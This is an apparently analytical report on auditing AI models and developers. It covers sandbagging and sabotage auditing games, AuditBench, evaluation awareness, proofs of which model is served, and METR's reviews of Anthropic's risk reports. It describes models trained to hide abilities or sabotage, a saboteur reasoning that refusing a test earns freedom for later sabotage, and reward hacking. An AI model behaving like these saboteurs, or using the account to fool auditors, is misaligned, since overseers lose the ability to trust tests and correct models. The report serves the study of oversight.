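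Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set auditors a harder problem. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. The auditors received five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. After 160 person-hours, they missed one of the two sandbagging models (a false acceptance rate of 50%) and wrongly flagged all of the other three (a false rejection rate of 100%).

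The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because the training reveals the ability in either case.

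Taylor and colleagues had one team of auditors and a handful of models, so their results don't give reliable error rates. The organisers also trained the models specifically to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Faults that arise by accident might be easier to find.

Human auditing teams are slow and expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so developers have built AI systems to do some of the auditing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, and reports that it found seven of ten planted behaviours. Anthropic used such agents in its published assessments of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

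In January 2026 Anthropic tested its own auditing procedure on five models, as reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team had trained three of the models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally does these audits then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

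The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged them in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left them out of the report. The averages hid them because even the two innocent models often behaved badly in smaller ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Anthropic could probably fix the omissions from the report, but the more serious limitation is that these models did not try to hide what they were doing. Both the models and the auditors also belonged to the developer, so the game was not a test of external verification.

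Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, turned the auditing game into a benchmark that anyone can repeat. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

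With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue. Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

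Access to the internals helped less than the earlier game might suggest. On the easiest models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they made the agent slightly worse. One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For models that cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code, one tool pointed to programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also distract it. When the agent could read transcripts collected by another automated auditor, its detection of excessive deference to users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but its detection of concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

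Some faults appear only in a narrow setting, like the payments agent's reused invoice numbers. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it, and no white-box tool helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic.

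All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the auditing agent isn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Such false positives were the main problem in the sandbagging game. The agent was a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than real ones, since training a model narrowly on one behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations.

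### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so the model score is probably out of date.

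Recognising a test matters if the model then behaves differently. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's game was asked to release another model without authorisation. Its written reasoning included a question about whether the situation was real or a test, and a note that refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

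Suppose the payments agent recognises 90% of test invoices as tests and always behaves well on those. Out of 1,000 clean tests, only about 100 show how it behaves when it thinks an invoice is real. If it never mistakes a real invoice for a test, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, the tests give no bound. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, and can't safely estimate it from how often the agent mentions being tested, because the agent may recognise a test without saying so.

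Low scores for evaluation awareness are hard to interpret. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) audited Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with Petri, an automated auditor that invents a situation, plays everyone in it except the audited model, and has other models score the result. Most of the scores for evaluation awareness were at the bottom of the scale. This could mean that the two models rarely recognised the tests, or only that they rarely showed any sign of recognising them.

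Auditors try to correct for evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic, for example by letting the automated auditor borrow details from a real codebase. Slater and colleagues found that this sharply reduced measured reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to "complete" an impossible programming task. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and audited model and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Two other pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase.

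Realism ratings also rose in the two pairs where reward hacking fell, so the lower scores may be closer to how the models behave in real use. But the codebase may also have limited the auditor to one kind of situation and made it worse at provoking the behaviour, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. When Slater and colleagues instead gave the auditor examples of the model's behaviour on a related benchmark, reward hacking rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase came from a short description of the benchmark that accompanied the examples. Readers can therefore learn little about how often the behaviour occurs from an audit report that gives a score without describing the auditor's instructions and materials.

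Auditors with white-box access can also intervene in the model directly. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests. When they altered its activations during a test to suppress its awareness of being tested, it behaved more as it would in real use. This is promising, but they knew what difference to look for. With an unfamiliar model, an auditor would find it hard to tell whether the change had removed that awareness or merely disrupted the model. A third approach is to monitor the model in real use.

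Some limits on testing apply even if the model has no awareness of anything. Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can sometimes tamper with it in a way that no efficient test detects.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An auditor may test one version of the payments agent while customers use another. The supplier may have updated the model without announcing it, switched to a compressed version to save money, or sent difficult requests to one model and easy ones to another. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the auditor's account and serve the audited model only to that account. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

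An auditor with white-box access can record a hash of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if even one weight changed. The hash identifies the file the auditor examined, but customers can't see which file produced their answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of the model version as an open problem for investigators with black-box access. There are three main ways to connect an audited model to the answers customers receive.

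One way to check whether a public service runs the model that was audited is to compare their outputs statistically. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the audited model and the service. Since a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the auditor calculates how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor mixes the answers together, divides them at random and repeats the calculation many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the two sources probably differ.

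Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across the changes they tried. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Different settings or a compressed model could also explain this result, so it does not show that the 11 services were dishonest or worse.

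Such a test costs little and needs no help from the supplier if the auditor has the original weights or saved enough answers during the audit. But a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. If the supplier uses another model for 1% of requests, there is a 37% chance that 100 test queries will all miss it. A supplier that recognises the queries can avoid detection altogether. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that those using text alone were poor at detecting small changes to the model and random substitution. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each word worked better, but many services don't reveal them.

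The second way is a zero-knowledge proof of inference, in which the supplier proves that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. It works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights but keeps them secret. The auditor checks that it matches the audited model.
2. A customer sends an input and receives an answer.
3. The supplier also sends a proof that the weights behind the commitment give this answer for this input. The customer checks it in far less time than the supplier needed to produce it.

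The proof uses methods related to the sum-check protocol. If the cryptographic assumptions hold and the software has no bugs, it would be practically impossible for the supplier to find a false proof. When the model samples words at random, the supplier must also prove that it generated the random numbers fairly. Otherwise, it could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked.

Computing time is the main obstacle. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, for a calculation that normally takes about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Later systems may be faster, but even a large improvement would leave proofs too slow to produce for every answer from a popular service.

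A supplier could instead record all its answers and prove only those that an auditor later picks at random. A sample of 300 would probably expose a supplier that used another model for 1% of its answers, but at 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours on one machine. The auditor would still have to trust that the record was complete. These proofs also usually cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so the auditor should test that version rather than assume it behaves exactly like the original.

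The third way, hardware attestation, relies on a chip that can report what it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded, and that software can hash the model's weights. The chip signs the hashes with its key. A customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with those in the audit report. The signed hashes must also be tied to the customer's connection, or the supplier could show hashes from one machine and send answers from another.

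Attestation takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips by Zhu and colleagues found that running language models in the protected mode usually slowed them by less than 7%. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware. Physical access is a particular concern, because the supplier being checked often owns the machines or rents them from a company that does. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from protected processors made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge an attestation report. Running the machines in an independent data centre could reduce this risk, but the customer would then have to trust the data centre.

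A customer might combine the methods, relying on attestation for everyday use, asking for occasional zero-knowledge proofs in case someone has stolen a key, and comparing outputs to catch careless changes. All three establish only which model ran, not whether it is safe. If the audited payments agent had the reused-number fault, a perfect proof would confirm that customers were using the faulty agent.

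Matching the models may also leave much of the system unchecked. The company could keep the same weights but change the agent's instructions, connect it to a new bank or let it write to the approvals file. An attestation or proof can cover the instructions and the surrounding software if its designers include them, but it can't show that an approval in the file is genuine.

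## What outside audits of AI developers have established

Testing the payments agent can't show whether two engineers review every change to it. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the company, including its change logs, its staff and the reasoning behind its safety claims. Since October 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR has published several audits of this kind, mostly of Anthropic. It has usually agreed with the company that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but often found the supporting evidence weaker than the company claimed.

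### How an audit of a developer differs from a test of a model

Someone auditing a developer starts from a claim the company has made, such as "this model is very unlikely to sabotage our research". The auditor asks what evidence the company has, whether that evidence supports the claim, and whether staff followed the procedures meant to produce it. Unlike a tester, who gives a model inputs and scores its outputs, an auditor may not run any tests. Much of the evidence may come from the developer's own tests.

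Suppose the payments company reports 1,000 test invoices processed without errors. A tester might run another 1,000, while an auditor would ask who chose the invoices, whether anyone discarded failures before counting, and whether the engineers have an old bug report about duplicate invoice numbers.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess a company as a whole. An auditor who examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole company makes what they call an abstraction error. For example, a developer may use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, and tests of its public products would miss any harm that model could do. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security (including protection against model theft) and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would check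 the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
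|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
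| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

An auditor at the lowest level might read a change log that the payments company supplied and confirm that two engineers signed every entry. The log supports the process claim only if it is complete. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to know that the company keeps no other log and that nobody can change the agent without leaving a record. Knowing this would probably require some independent control over the company's computers, which helps explain why nobody can rule out deception yet.

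The levels describe the audit, not the company's safety, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards were poor. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

### The pilot sabotage report of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or planting hidden weaknesses in code. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them,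 and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed consistent across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether each claim in this argument had enough evidence and whether the reasoning was sound, and then stated whether METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind a previous decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's safety thresholds.

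METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the review would depend on. The company had to state whether it could confirm each one and explain why. The assumptions included:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently hide an ability relevant to the safety thresholds.
- Nobody had altered the model's written reasoning or trained it to look harmless.
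- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test at any point in its training.
- METR knew of every tool, setting or technique that would make the model substantially more capable.

An outsider can hardly discover such things by questioning the model. But a checklist depends on the company answering truthfully and on the person who fills it in knowing the answers. METR therefore asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. This is weak evidence, because if one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, a randomly chosen interviewee would still have a 90% chance of not knowing.

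METR's follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and it could easily have remained in the published report if nobody outside the company had asked.

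An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine and three. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the report's main conclusion, and critical if it would probably change that conclusion. It found no critical issues. The drop does not exactly match the number of corrections, because METR added some new issues and Anthropic resolved others in conversation.

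Two of the three significant issues METR raised were that Opus 4 could have learned to pursue a misaligned goal without ever writing about it, and that it might recognise tests without any visible reasoning. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. That difficulty would depend on the company's precautions.

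METR was also unimpressed by evidence from auditing games, including one in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that METR was not surprised when auditors found them, particularly auditors who could search the training data. It doubted that the same methods would catch subtle or rare behaviours.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to be very dangerous. That reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also could not check some facts, such as Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4 over earlier models. METR has acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review, which means, in the terms of Brundage and colleagues, that it could not rule out deception.

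Anthropic read the review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR had also compared the redacted report with the original and judged the redactions small, correctly marked and reasonable.

### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from uneventful weeks

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were considerably more capable, and METR had more objections. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR recommends that readers use its earlier review of an 11 February version, because that review assesses the report as METR originally received it. Both reviews reach the same overall conclusion.

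METR again received the unredacted text and an internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about particular passages. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it answered "uncertain" to one of the four claims supporting this conclusion, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

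One of METR's two major objections was that the model might have recognised the tests as artificial. Anthropic had relied on invented scenarios and had not analysed in depth how recognising them as artificial would affect the model's behaviour. Other testing had found clearly misaligned behaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. This behaviour was not severe, but it suggested the assessment might have missed other problems too.

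METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small employee survey, which METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Some of the evidence changed while METR was examining it. Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without anyone noticing. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for bad incentives in its training tasks had failed on 4% of them. A basic human check had found nothing to suggest that these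 tasks were worse than the rest.

METR marked one issue as resolved by private correspondence and downgraded others. Readers can see that METR changed its mind, but they often can't see the information that changed it. The report itself also had five redactions. METR thought all five protected something legitimate, although it suggested a better label for one and thought Anthropic could have published part of another.

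METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. That record is reasonable evidence, because millions of people will try things that no tester thought of. But under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor who knew nothing else could conclude from four uneventful weeks only that the next four had an even chance of being uneventful. Even that conclusion assumes that people would notice an incident, and a model subtly sabotaging safety research would try to keep them from noticing.

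Evidence from the first weeks of use is not available before a model's release, so the decision to release Opus 4.6 had to rest on the other evidence, which METR found weaker. If developers routinely rely on those weeks to complete the case for safety, the public is in effect taking part in the safety test.

### Reviews of a whole company

METR (2026) also found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section addresses the concern that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the lack of detail in the answers, and pointed out that people are generally bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also thought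 the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the research itself.

A finding like this means that the company had not shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to keep it private.

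METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each developer as a whole, then combine the assessments into a public report on the industry. Evidence would come from real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. METR says it published the first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, covering four companies in February and March. Such an assessment can include internal models and company-wide safeguards, which a review of one released model may leave out. Its conclusions apply only to the period it covers.

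METR continues to evaluate individual models before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, it had ten business days of access through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. The evaluators' voluntary standard describes 20 business days as often necessary. METR published its summary on 22 September 2026.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR's deepest audit so far took about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It set out to measure whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic's staff had supplied much more than a tester would normally see, as METR explains in passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*:

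- scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount spent on running them;
- records of the computing power used for training and of improvements in the efficiency of algorithms;
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them;
- counts of code changes, and records of who had contributed to the company's progress;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on an agreed range of topics that excluded some particularly sensitive ones.

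The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data, carried out analysis and commented on METR's work. This probably helped METR avoid mistakes, but it also meant that METR relied on the company it was auditing to find and explain much of the evidence. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had been gaining points since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

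METR also estimated, more subjectively, that improvement on well-specified tasks was again about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider because it allows for more than the noise in the scores. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any comparison with it. But further automation of research could push the rate above METR's estimate.

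The acceleration is harder to explain than to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and was not yet making the important contributions by itself.

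The employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, if half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

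METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor with less access or less time might have published one of those earlier views.

### The company's public and private reports

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's report of August 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

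METR read both the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

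The public statement may well have been true, but someone who read only that version could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Uncovering this required an auditor with access to the company's internal documents, because testing a model could not have revealed it.

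### What the auditor learned and what the public can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that some of these redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

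Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained further in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right trade-off, though it was still considering the matter.

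This reason is plausible, and it would apply equally to an honest company and one with something to hide. Readers can't tell from the public text which redactions were necessary. They know that METR considers the missing evidence important and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret it, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence. As Infobae reports, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

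The index scores are the part outsiders can examine most closely, since they can test the released models themselves. But according to thezvi, the released models alone would also fit a sudden jump by one model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models, which outsiders can't run. The public can check METR's arithmetic on the unreleased models' scores, but has to trust that METR reported the scores it saw and that Anthropic gave it correct ones.

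Readers learn a lot from the assessment only if they trust METR, because they can confirm very little of it themselves. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle let them check the conclusion without seeing the confidential evidence, but nobody has one for a judgement about why research is speeding up. Letting more people see the evidence is more practical. For example, thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If several independent people read the full text of about 100 pages, they could at least establish whether METR's interpretation was unusual, without making the confidential evidence public.

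Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began a different arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with the biological-risk evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

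The embedded evaluation began while METR was still working on its assessment of research acceleration, but McCandlish described the two as separate. The redaction terms of the November assessment therefore do not show what an embedded evaluator may publish. Anthropic announced that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that the evaluators are to share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. However, the November assessment showed that a company can keep a great deal of control over the evidence even when the evaluator has a right to publish results.

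Employee-like access could remove one weakness of the assurance checklist, which is that auditors learn only about matters somebody thought to include. A person who can read internal discussions and talk to colleagues may come across a problem by accident. At the payments company, for example, an engineer might mention the old bug report over lunch. But even an actual employee of a large company sees only a small part of it, and may not realise that a document is missing.

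Long access can also make an auditor less independent. Evaluators who work beside the staff for months may come to share their assumptions, or avoid criticising people they will meet the next morning. Brundage and colleagues propose several protections that would apply to auditors generally:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company.
- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.
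- People would have to wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction.
- A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part more easily than most. KSL reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If Anthropic ended the relationship, METR could survive financially but could not carry out another assessment like the one in November.

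In December 2025, Accenture announced a business partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it would not need this partnership to stay in business. But the people responsible for the partnership might still lose money or status if their colleagues published a damaging evaluation. Whether this compromises the evaluation depends on how well Accenture separates the partnership staff from the evaluators, who pays for the work, and whether Anthropic can end the contract because it dislikes the result.

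Timing can add to the pressure on an evaluator. KSL reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, possibly the largest such sale ever. METR published findings that Anthropic might not have wanted discussed just before the sale, which is some evidence of METR's independence. The agreement set out METR's publication rights before anyone knew the results, which is probably a better safeguard than relying on either side's goodwill.

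### What the law and the White House accord require

Much of this auditing is voluntary. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with other leading AI companies in September 2026, and says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so no court could order a company that stopped admitting auditors to let them back in, though the company would face criticism.

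Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

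California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. Registration would make auditors easier to hold to account, but would not show that they had seen enough evidence.

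A law that required auditors to confirm that a developer follows its published framework would make developers' claims about their processes more reliable. For example, if a payments company promised that two engineers would review every change, an auditor could check this using change logs and interviews. But the certificate would cover only whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while one with a demanding framework might fail over a minor lapse. Customers who saw only the certificates might choose the wrong company. To prevent this, the law would also have to set a minimum standard for the framework, or let the auditor criticise it.

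## What a learned verifier's approval is worth

A popular language model produces far more answers than people could check, so developers and customers often use a second model to check the first. This learned verifier can assess things that nobody knows how to check with code, such as whether a summary of a contract omits an important clause, but its approval doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. The value of its approval depends on how often it approves wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how often the model it checks is right.

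### Outcome scorers, step scorers and judges

An outcome scorer, or outcome reward model, estimates the chance that a complete answer to a question is right. To train one for mathematics, developers collect many attempted solutions, label each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer, and train a model to predict the labels. This makes labelling easy, but a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as right.

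A step scorer, or process reward model, scores each step of the working. It learns from example solutions whose steps people or other models have labelled. If the payments agent writes "invoice 4417 matches approval 4417" and then "approval found, so pay", a step scorer could give the first step a low score because the approval is from last year. Labelling steps is harder than comparing final answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an estimate that mistakes affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public collection of labelled steps.

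A language model used as a judge needs no special training. It receives a prompt containing the task, the answer and the criteria, and writes a verdict, such as "yes" or a score from 1 to 5. Developers can also train a model specifically to write such verdicts.

A judge that reports only whole-number scores can fail to rank one attempt above another. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks. When it gave whole-number scores, about 27% of comparisons ended in a tie. They then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. With this method, a model that assigns 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 produces 4.4 instead of 4.

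Averaging over a 20-point scale removed the ties but not the mistakes. In one pair of attempts, only one of which was correct, the ordinary judge scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88. With averaging, it scored the correct attempt higher in 77 runs and the wrong one higher in 23.

### How likely an approved answer is to be correct

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. Of all the answers, a share pT are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

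pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

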